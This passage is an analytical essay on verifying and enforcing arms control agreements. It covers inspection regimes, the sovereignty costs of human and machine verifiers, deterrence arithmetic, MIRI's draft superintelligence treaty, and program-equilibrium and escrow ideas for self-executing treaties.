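According to Bradley and Kelley, letting inspectors enter a country carries a higher sovereignty cost than a duty to send in reports. The cost is also higher when the inspecting body can declare a state in breach rather than only collect information, when it is independent and so harder for its members to control, and especially when its work touches territory or national security. The same clause can also impose very different costs on two states. The Dominican Republic gives up almost nothing by accepting nuclear inspections,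 because it has neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, whereas Iran gives up a great deal.

### At the factory gate

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived outside the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. Soviet inspectors had a matching post outside a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the Pershing missile. The arrangement lasted 13 years. Inspectors could examine any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to enter the factory, so each host kept its authority inside the fence.

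The START I treaty on long-range weapons, in force from 1994, provided for round-the-clock monitoring at certain plants. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) suggests that permanent monitoring was dropped because it was expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more. Unequal monitoring was probably another reason. By 2009 Russia was still building mobile missiles and the United States was not, so Americans were watching a Russian factory while no Russians were watching an American one.

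New START let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Both sides stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume, arguing that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its inspectors out of the United States and would make inspections one-sided. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and President Putin cited Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Washington then revoked the Russian inspectors' visas.

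Wasil and colleagues note that the United States and Russia both said they would still respect New START's limits on warheads and missiles. The two governments found it easier to keep obeying the limits than to keep admitting each other's inspectors. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, neither had inspected the other's missiles for almost six years.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

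The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Congressional Research Service (2001) called its verification system the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty, partly because it reaches civilian factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have made thousands of routine visits to declared plants.

The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a search of any site, declared or not. The inspectors can arrive on 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse them. It may still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate with the inspectors over which rooms they see, a practice called managed access. The United States originally wanted "any time, anywhere" searches but dropped that demand during the negotiations.

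Opponents in Washington still thought the convention went too far. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* objected to a large international bureaucracy with authority to search members' territory, and predicted that the searches would not catch governments determined to cheat.

In April 1997 the US Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions (Clinton, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997) that were binding on the President (U.S. Senate, 1997). One stopped inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the country for analysis. According to Vote Smart, which tracks American politicians' votes, others affirmed that the US Constitution outranks the convention and capped the annual American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million. The law implementing the convention also allowed the President to block a challenge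 inspection.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the rules on samples and on blocking searches were meant to protect national security and trade secrets, so secrecy was part of the motive. But a rule affirming the Constitution's supremacy protects no secret, and the power to block searches lets Washington refuse one even at a site with nothing to hide. Supporters of the convention warned that other governments might use these exceptions as an excuse for their own.

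No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first quarter-century. A government that demands one risks a demand in return, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The threat of a search may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Members have in effect accepted a very intrusive power on the understanding that they would hardly ever use it.

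The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 more over secrecy and effectiveness than over authority. Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, said the draft would not improve confidence in compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The draft did much to protect its members' sovereignty, and hosts would largely have decided how much visitors saw on routine visits to laboratories. This made the protocol easier to accept in one respect, but it also strengthened the American argument that the visits would catch no violators.

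### A stricter standard for nuclear inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found how much nuclear work Iraq had hidden, and the IAEA's members drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. It gives inspectors access to places outside a country's declared nuclear sites, usually on 24 hours' notice, and lets them take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. Countries choose whether to join, and more than 140 have brought it into force.

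Most states that have accepted the Additional Protocol resemble the Dominican Republic more than Iran, so the number of adherents shows less than it seems to. The holdouts are more informative. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further inspection duties until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has long objected to accepting more while Israel stays outside the NPT. Both governments were objecting to unequal treatment, which a guarantee of confidentiality would not fix. The United States, one of the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises, can exclude activities that bear directly on its national security from its own version of the Additional Protocol.

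Brazil accepts close inspection from an equal. Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina, which once had rival nuclear programmes, have run a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

### Inspection after defeat

Iraq accepted far more than any of these states because it had lost a war. The UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the 1991 ceasefire and kept an oil embargo in place until Iraq complied. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which handled chemical, biological and missile programmes, could in principle go anywhere at any time. Its inspectors destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and kept finding things that Iraq had denied having.

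UNSCOM's inspectors also met constant obstruction, some of it over status. In early 1998 Iraq refused to let them search eight presidential sites. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan settled the crisis by arranging for senior diplomats to accompany the inspectors and by promising that UNSCOM would respect Iraq's security, sovereignty and dignity. The diplomats mattered because they changed who entered the president's property and on what terms, though they did nothing to stop information from leaking.

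Inspections in Iraq ended in December 1998, when UNSCOM withdrew its staff shortly before American and British air strikes. A few weeks later, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had complained of this for years.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The IAEA has had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the two countries killed Iran's Supreme Leader in new strikes. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the other sites. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran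 to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that on 13 November the agency asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors.

Some of Iran's objections concern secrecy. Iran told other IAEA members that inspectors' findings could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it plan further attacks. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said the agency probably wanted to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

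Other objections concern authority. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said Iran would decide on each inspection request separately, would reconsider which inspectors to admit, and had a legal right to suspend its inspection duties altogether. *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reports these remarks in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, he objects to the IAEA's "tone of entitlement". In Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*, Iran's mission calls the IAEA board's findings *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers) and complains that the board includes what it calls the aggressor.

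An inspector that forgot what it saw would address the first group of complaints but not the second. Iran may also have an unstated motive. The missing uranium could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, and a government that wanted to keep the option of building them would give the same public reasons. Inspectors still have access to Bushehr, which suggests that Iran does not reject all inspection, but Iran also has the least to hide at that plant.

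### Why governments agreed

The most successful inspection arrangements have been reciprocal. The posts at Votkinsk and Magna mirrored each other, and Brazil and Argentina inspect each other on the same terms. Russia stopped admitting American inspectors when it concluded that it could no longer inspect the United States. Unequal rules have also lasted. Under the NPT, most countries accept inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers need not accept, though Brazil and Egypt cite this inequality when they refuse anything more.

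Limiting the scope of inspections also helped. Factories admit OPCW inspectors to look at declared chemicals, and the Soviet Union could tolerate foreigners outside a gate more easily than inside a workshop. But a cheat will try to work outside the agreed scope. Finding the secret laboratories that D warns about would require something closer to a challenge inspection, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been unwilling to demand.

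States defeated in war gave inspectors the widest access but cooperated least. Offering rewards worked better for a while. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted strict limits and extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept complying at first after the United States left the deal in 2018, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. The OPCW and the IAEA offer a smaller but steadier reward by helping states with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy.

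These cases cannot be compared cleanly. The missile treaty was reciprocal, but Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West at the time and might have accepted less equal terms. Iraq also had more to hide than Brazil.

### Would a machine be easier to admit?

The best argument that AI would lower the sovereignty costs of inspection is that it could avoid some of what states have disliked about human inspectors. Governments quarrel over inspectors' nationalities, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Inspectors also use judgement. Bradley and Kelley think this raises the sovereignty costs of delegation when an international body's members disagree, because the body is then more likely to use its discretion in controversial ways. A fixed list of questions, applied by a machine to both parties alike, would leave less room for such discretion.

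Fixed questions could also prevent a body's authority from growing. Bradley and Kelley write that the United States agreed in the 1960s to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over the treatment of consular officials. From the late 1990s the court used that power to rule on American death-penalty cases involving foreigners, and the United States withdrew its consent. A machine limited to the questions in the treaty could not extend its mandate in this way unless someone updated it.

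Some evidence suggests that governments would rather be monitored by instruments than by people. By 1962 the Soviet Union had turned against permanent seismic posts with foreign staff on its territory, but that December Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three sealed automatic stations there. The Americans wanted more stations and still insisted on visits. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reflects a similar preference. Governments in 89 countries agreed to host its monitoring stations, which record continuously, while a visit to a suspicious site would need votes from 30 of the 51 members of its council.

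Iran has treated cameras differently from inspectors. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol but let many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras keep recording. It kept the recordings and said it would hand them over if sanctions ended and erase them otherwise. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras.

In each of these cases the host kept much of the control. Khrushchev could have dug up the boxes, host countries run most of the test-ban stations, and Iran stored the recordings. This suggests that a machine intrudes less on sovereignty largely because the state can switch it off or keep its data. A verifier that D could rely on would have to prevent R from doing either, and few governments have accepted one like that.

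The opposing argument is that such a machine would intrude more on a state's sovereignty than any human inspector. New START allowed 18 visits a year, each of limited length, so the host remained in charge of its own bases for most of the year. A machine would read R's laboratory records continuously. R could no longer decide on each request as it came, a right Iran claims. It could only cut the machine off, which everyone would see as a breach.

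A fixed list of questions also removes the bargaining that has made inspection tolerable. Managed access works because an inspector and an official can agree on site to cover a piece of equipment. In 2004 Brazil put screens around its centrifuges, and the IAEA eventually agreed on a way to check the plant without a full view of them. A machine limited to a fixed list would have recorded an obstruction. An advanced AI could presumably negotiate as well as a person, but it would then have discretion, and an AI inspector was supposed to be easier to accept because it had none. D and R would have to choose between an inspector that cannot make allowances and one that might make them unpredictably.

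Domestic law would also make inspection harder in some countries. The US Senate's conditions for approving the Chemical Weapons Convention required a warrant when an owner refused a search. American lawyers would probably question whether any warrant could cover a system that searches continuously and runs software written partly by foreigners.

Foreign software is the most concrete of these worries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain whether one of its AI chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. American legislators had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips could do either. China was reacting to a rule that Washington meant to impose alone, so it might view a jointly designed device more favourably. Still, this hostile reaction is the closest China has come to an official response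 to a machine verifier inside its data centres.

UNSCOM's history gives governments a reason for that suspicion. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the relay system that carried pictures from the UN's monitoring cameras, which were supposed to be the impersonal part of the inspections. Even a device with no hidden purpose can cause a dispute. In 1990 Soviet officials sent three missiles through the gate at Votkinsk without letting the American team X-ray them, soon after the team got its scanner working. Both governments had approved the scanner in principle, but they then had to settle in detail how the Americans would operate it.

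Official statements do little to settle whether governments would rather admit a machine than a human inspector. President Trump's offer of an AI verification system for biological weapons suggests that a government opposed to foreign inspectors for a quarter of a century might find software more acceptable. But none of the uses that US officials later listed in Geneva, as recorded by The Trench, would send a foreign machine into an American laboratory. No one seems to have surveyed officials or the public on the question.

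The sovereignty costs of machine inspection probably depend on which of the four functions the machine performs. If it only gathers evidence, R can avoid admitting foreign officials and arguing over their nationality. If it also issues binding findings, it takes over the role that Iran's mission disputes. Iran objected to who sits on the board that judges it, and R could object in the same way to whoever wrote the machine's questions.

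## Enforcement after a violation is found

Even if D and R both admit a verifier and it proves that R is cheating, R may face no consequences. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem during the test-ban talks in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

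Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, sorted the possible consequences for a violator. World opinion might turn against it. The injured country might respond politically, and it might also rearm, either to the level it would have reached without the treaty or beyond it. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He also thought that rearming only to the no-treaty level was a weak threat, since a violator would at worst end up where it started.

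A stronger deterrent would be for the injured country to treat the violation as proof of hostile intent and build up its forces well beyond the old level. Iklé called this a double sacrifice, because the injured country would have to pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race. A violator could reasonably doubt that its rival would accept both.

History gives some support to Iklé's pessimism. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a National Institute for Public Policy study presented as an answer to Iklé, includes German violations of the Treaty of Versailles among its four cases. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Hitler announced it himself, and France and Britain only protested. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, American officials reported every year from 2014 to 2017 that Russia was violating the treaty on intermediate-range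 missiles. The United States did not leave the treaty until 2019.

### What a cheat expects to pay

Suppose cheating is worth G to R. Let d be the chance that D discovers the violation, r the chance that anyone then responds, and P the loss that response would cause R. R's expected loss from cheating is d × r × P, and R will cheat if this is less than G.

If D discovers 95% of violations, responds to one in five, and imposes a penalty of 4G, R's expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.2 × 4G, or 0.76G, so cheating is still worthwhile. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 0.8G. Raising the chance of a response to 30%, with detection still at 95%, would raise it to 1.14G, and R would do better to comply. The earlier calculations about test-ban inspections assumed that a response was certain. When it isn't, better detectors may add very little deterrence.

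Iklé's remark about heads and tails also follows from this formula. If the response only takes away R's gain, P equals G, and R expects to lose less than G unless both detection and response are certain. Such a response can deter R only if cheating has costs of its own. If a secret programme costs R 0.1G, for example, the threat deters R once d × r exceeds 0.9.

D could threaten a more severe penalty instead, but imposing it would also put a greater burden on D. If D doubles the penalty to 8G and its chance of responding falls from 20% to 10%, the expected penalty stays the same. The best argument for handing the response to a machine is that an enforcer that always responded could use much milder penalties. If 95% of violations are detected, deterring them takes a penalty of just over 1.05G when a response is certain, but more than 5.2G when the enforcer responds one time in five.

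The argument depends on accurate findings. If the verifier wrongly accuses a compliant state with probability f, then R faces an expected penalty of f × r × P even if it obeys the treaty. R's incentive to comply is the difference between the expected penalties for cheating and for complying, so deterrence requires (d − f) × r × P to be greater than G. In the example with a 30% chance of response, a 25% chance of false accusation would cut this difference from 1.14G to 0.84G, and R would cheat.

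Roberts explains why a response to a violation is often unlikely when a treaty has many members. A violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. He observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. Governments may also doubt the evidence, which has often come from the United States. In the 1980s Washington failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxic weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Later it could not persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons.

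Roberts adds that some governments find it easier to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violator. A machine verifier that every member trusted would remove that excuse, raising r as well as d. But it would not give distant governments a new reason to care about the outcome.

### Four kinds of enforcement

The size and likelihood of the penalty depend on what the enforcer does. Suppose a machine has found that R is violating the ban.

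| Kind of enforcement | What R loses | Equipment a machine would need | Authority it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal withdrawal | The other side's restraint | Control over whatever holds D back, such as locks on D's own chips | To release D from its promise |
| Sanctions | Trade or money | Links to payment, customs and export systems, or a deposit that R made beforehand | From each government whose banks and companies take part |
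| Denial | The banned activity itself | Locks inside R's equipment, or cyber tools or weapons that can reach the site | To act on R's property or territory |
| Punishment by force | More than it gained by cheating | Armed forces able to defeat R's | To make war on R |

Reciprocal withdrawal is the easiest response for the machine to carry out, because it requires no action inside R. The machine could act within seconds, whereas the United States took five years to withdraw from the missile treaty. But Iklé considered this response too weak, and it cannot stop a breakout. If a dozen countries have joined the ban, releasing all of them because of R's violation also harms the eleven that complied.

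Roberts thinks governments have learned a lot about using sanctions well, for instance by targeting particular companies. He cites Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s and credited sanctions with helping to bring its leaders to the decisions Washington wanted. But North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. A machine could seize a deposit reliably, since R would have handed over the money in advance. But if R thought the new weapon would permanently settle its rivalry with D, no deposit it could afford would deter it.

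Denial reduces G, so it can work without any further penalty. Its mildest form is a lock in a chip, which harms nobody and which the machine's operators can undo if the finding was wrong. If R can work without equipment that has such locks, denial means sabotage or bombing, with less certain results. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq assigned many more people to a secret programme. The 2025 strikes on Iran damaged its plants, but inspectors also lost track of its enriched uranium. After either kind of denial, R's engineers would still know how to build the weapon.

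A force sent to punish R has to overcome R's army as well as reach one site. It also has to decide how much damage is enough, which the treaty's negotiators could hardly specify for every case.

Some scholars of international law object to the whole approach because they think most violations come from ambiguous rules, governments' limited ability to keep their promises, or unexpected social and economic changes. In their view, punishment is usually misplaced and often too costly. Critics reply that compliance looks good largely because most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. D and R's ban would require each side to resist a large temptation, so the critics' point seems more relevant here. The objection still matters for smaller breaches, such as a late report, which a machine should ask about rather than punish.

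### Breakout time and response time

Enforcement can prevent a breakout only if response time is shorter than breakout time. Breakout time runs from the start of the violation until R has a decisive advantage. Response time covers all four functions, from detecting the violation to carrying out the response.

Suppose R needs 90 days to build the weapon. Inspectors need 30 days to notice, a board needs 20 to reach a finding, governments need 60 to agree on a response, and their forces need 14 to act. The whole process takes 124 days, so the response comes too late. An AI system that assessed the evidence in one day and chose a response in another would cut the total to 46 days.

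Most of that time is saved in the decision step, which is why fixing penalties in advance is appealing. A machine would shorten the other steps only if it also had better sensors or forces already near the site. If R hid its work for the first 80 days, even a response in 16 days would fail. The d in the formula should therefore count only discoveries made early enough for a response to succeed.

Treaties can also lengthen breakout time. According to American officials, the 2015 nuclear deal raised the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Removing centrifuges and shipping out enriched uranium gave governments that disagree and act slowly more time to respond. For a treaty between rivals, lengthening breakout time may be safer than automating the response.

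### Schelling's nervous world

Time matters most if the agreement works and everyone disarms. In "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that countries without weapons would still know how to make them, and would still deter one another through their ability to rearm. He returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), when nuclear abolition had become popular among senior American statesmen, and complained that hardly anyone had asked why a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than one with a few.

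Schelling treated the question of whether a country has the bomb as a question of how many bombs it could make and how soon. He compared it to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It doesn't really, he said, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, so he thought a responsible government would keep some hidden and assume that others had done the same.

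If war seemed near, every former nuclear power would hurry to rebuild. The first to succeed might use its few bombs on its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to do so unless the rivals let its inspectors in to dismantle the laboratories. Governments would foresee this and keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", with targets chosen in advance. Schelling concluded that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

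Reciprocal withdrawal is dangerous here because of the timing. If D and R each need 90 days to rebuild and D detects R's work after 30 days, R will be the only one with the weapon for a month. D can close the gap by preparing to rebuild within 60 days, but R will reason the same way. D's preparations also shorten its breakout time, and R cannot tell whether they are for responding to a violation or for breaking out.

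Schelling saw a precedent in the mobilisations of 1914, which relied on railways and army reserves. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), he describes them as hard to stop once they had begun, and dangerous to stop. A machine that let D rearm as soon as it detected R rearming would save D time, but it would also remove the pause in which the two governments might have discovered a mistake.

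The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours disarmament, argues in a reply to Schelling that countries would be much less eager to rebuild nuclear weapons in a crisis than he supposed, and less alarmed if a rival did. It also disputes that nuclear weapons kept the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, which makes a world without them look less dangerous. Neither side has a historical example to cite, because no group of rival nuclear powers has ever disarmed together. But Schelling's argument holds if even one government is frightened enough to rebuild, so the reply has to be right about every government.

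Both sides could accept that the treaty should cover rearmament. According to Brookings (2012), Michael O'Hanlon does not oppose abolition but wants clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. Schelling tentatively suggested a crash rearmament agreement, under which every side would build a small deterrent and the existing inspectors would check the numbers. A machine verifier might help, because the parties would have to count each other's weapons quickly while relations were at their worst.

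### A draft treaty that relies on states

One of the most detailed human arrangements to compare with proposals for machine enforcement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The draft is an illustration, not a finished legal text.

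Under one draft agreement, an International Superintelligence Agency would monitor AI chips. Its fifteen-member council, which would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could approve a surprise inspection by majority vote, with no veto, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take what the draft calls Protective Actions.

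The treaty would let any member take actions such as cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware if it had credible evidence that a state or other group was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to, even if that state had never joined the treaty. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in an emergency the member would have to try measures such as sanctions first. The member would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and could not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the action, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

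This arrangement covers two of the four kinds of enforcement, leaving out deliberate punishment and reciprocal withdrawal. MIRI's designers could not sensibly use withdrawal because they think a second superintelligence project would endanger the state that started it. They also make leaving the agreement harder than usual. A state must give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves, and it remains a legitimate target afterwards.

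By the draft's figures, there might be little time to respond to a violation. A cluster of 16 of the draft's standard chips would need about two years at full speed to reach the banned threshold, so small clusters can go unmonitored. A government that seized 100,000 monitored chips would pass the threshold in under three hours, while the ordinary dispute procedure gives an accused state five days just to explain itself. A run a thousand times larger would still take that government almost four months, and nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous.

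The weakness that Iklé described remains, because members may act but are not required to. The United States or China might well sabotage a data centre in a small country, but few governments would bomb one in either of those nuclear-armed states, so r would be lowest for the states most able to cheat. The promise not to retaliate has a commitment problem, since a government that has just lost its data centres has a strong incentive to break it. The state that acts also judges its own evidence before acting. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly over weapons that turned out not to exist, and a later review would not have undone the war.

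MIRI's fuller report on the agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, replaces the fifteen-member council with one that initially includes only the United States and China. This fits the distribution of power, and the two could put heavy pressure on everyone else. The report estimates that without worldwide enforcement, the next-closest developer would catch up with them within a couple of years. But if one of the two accused the other of a violation, the council would presumably deadlock.

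A machine without an army could improve this arrangement by giving the council a finding that did not come from a government with a stake in the outcome, and by switching off monitored chips as soon as a banned run began. The draft already lists mechanisms inside chips as a possible verification method and requires owners to power down hardware that inspectors cannot verify. The treaty would still depend on a state willing to act if R had hidden chips.

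### A force stronger than any violator

The enforcer would need its own forces to remove that dependence. Suppose, as a simplification, that military strengths can be added together, and that D has 10 units and R has 8. An enforcer with 3 units could decide a war between them by joining either side. But it would need the other side's help to fight either one, so the chance of a response would again depend on a government's decision.

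The enforcer needs more than 10 units to defeat any violator on its own, which makes it the strongest single military power. If D and R cut their forces to 1 unit each, an enforcer with 2 would be enough, as Davies and the world federalists hoped, but it would still be the strongest. It would also have to stay ahead of any forces either state could hide or quickly rebuild.

The enforcer does not have to be stronger than both states combined, however. If the two states have 10 and 8 units, an enforcer with between 10 and 18 could defeat either one but not both together, so D and R could still jointly overthrow it if it went wrong. Above 18, they could not overthrow it, and it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The range between 10 and 18 is the best answer to the worry that enforcement requires an unchallengeable ruler, but it works only if D and R can unite against the enforcer, and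 they needed an enforcer because they could not trust each other.

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling did not expect to find an ideal strategy for such a force, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could hardly find one for themselves. An enforcer's threat of massive retaliation would not be believable if R committed a small violation. If R planned a large one, it would have good reason to attack the enforcer first. Spreading the enforcer's bases among many countries would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but would also put the bases within reach of the governments it was supposed to police.

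A machine might carry out its threats more reliably than a committee of governments, which would address the problem of resolve. The other difficulties would remain, and states would keep disputing the size of the force. If R grew from 8 units to 12, an enforcer with 11 could no longer stop it. D would want the enforcer enlarged at once, while R, now the stronger state, would have good reason to refuse.

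## Self-executing agreements and treaty-following AI

D and R could avoid the dispute over the size of an outside force if their own equipment, or money they had already handed over, carried out the response. Their deal would then be a self-executing agreement. (Lawyers also call a treaty self-executing when a country's courts can apply it without a new domestic law, which is a different idea.)

Self-execution is about whether anyone decides at the time, whereas third-party enforcement is about who acts. An agreement can have either without the other.

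| | Someone decides when a violation occurs | Nobody decides when a violation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **The states act** | D's government leaves the treaty after R cheats | Locks on D's chips open when a verifier reports that R has cheated |
| **An outside body acts** | The Security Council votes for sanctions | A machine enforcer seizes R's deposit under a fixed rule |

If states' own AI systems could verify and enforce an agreement on their own, nobody would need to build an authority above the states. Game theorists have shown that this kind of self-enforcement is possible in principle, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

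### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that will choose that player's action. A computer can read a program as text as well as run it, so each program can examine the other before choosing. Suppose D and R both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that builds the weapon alone gets 4. If both states submit Tennenholtz's program, the texts match, so neither builds and each gets 3. If R submits anything else, D's program builds the weapon, and R gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. R can no longer cheat while D holds back, because D's program checks R's program before choosing.

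Tennenholtz also proves more generally that, for any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. The programs enforce the outcome by holding down the payoff of any player who submits a different text. Many lopsided deals also meet the payoff condition, so the theorem doesn't determine which deal D and R should choose.

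Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Similarly, a routine software update in R could end the treaty.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of matching. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. FairBot can't just simulate the other program, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

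Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they search long enough, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Let A be the statement that D's program cooperates, and B the statement that R's does. D's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and R's cooperates if it finds a proof of A. If "A and B" had a proof, each program could find the proof it needed, and both would cooperate. It is therefore provable that if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are true. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that whenever a standard system of arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. A proof of "A and B" therefore exists, so both programs can find the proofs they need and cooperate.

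FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its logic is sound. Two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, defects against such a program. Governments might prefer FairBot, since PrudentBot would have one state build the weapon because the other had renounced it unconditionally.

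Later work relaxes other parts of the setup. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) does without proofs. Its program usually simulates the other program and copies what it does, but occasionally cooperates without simulating, which keeps the simulations from going on forever. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) considers players with private information, whose programs can reveal it under chosen conditions. In theory, R's program could disclose its military sites only to a program that could not use the information to attack. This would solve the problem Coe and Vaynman identified: D cannot credibly promise not to exploit what inspections reveal.

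All these results assume that each side can read the code that will actually make the other side's choice. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial feature of their model, and warn that the computations might be impractically long. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents would now cooperate in a one-time prisoner's dilemma, and they don't think their theorems would be straightforward to apply to governments. Large AI models add a further difficulty because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program.

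The models also assume that the players do nothing outside the code. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not carry out the actions they choose. Even if D's program confirmed that R's program chose restraint, a team in R could still build the weapon on orders that never passed through any program.

### Money in a ledger and missiles in a silo

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds an asset and releases it when an agreed condition is met. Escrow has worked between enemies. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the money could go partly to Iran and partly to its creditors. Iran could release the hostages without relying on an American promise to pay afterwards.

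A smart contract automates the escrow agent's job. In *Regulating AGI*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro quotes Nick Szabo's 1997 definition of smart contracts as contracts "enforced by physical property (such as hardware or software) instead of by law." On the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, a smart contract is a program that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. D and R could each deposit money in one, under a rule that sends a violator's deposit to the other side.

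This works because ownership of the money consists of an entry in the ledger, so the program can transfer the money by changing that entry. If a ledger recorded that R's missiles now belonged to D, R's soldiers would still be guarding them in their silos. The program also cannot observe what happens in a laboratory, so someone must report to it that R has cheated, and the payment is only as reliable as that report.

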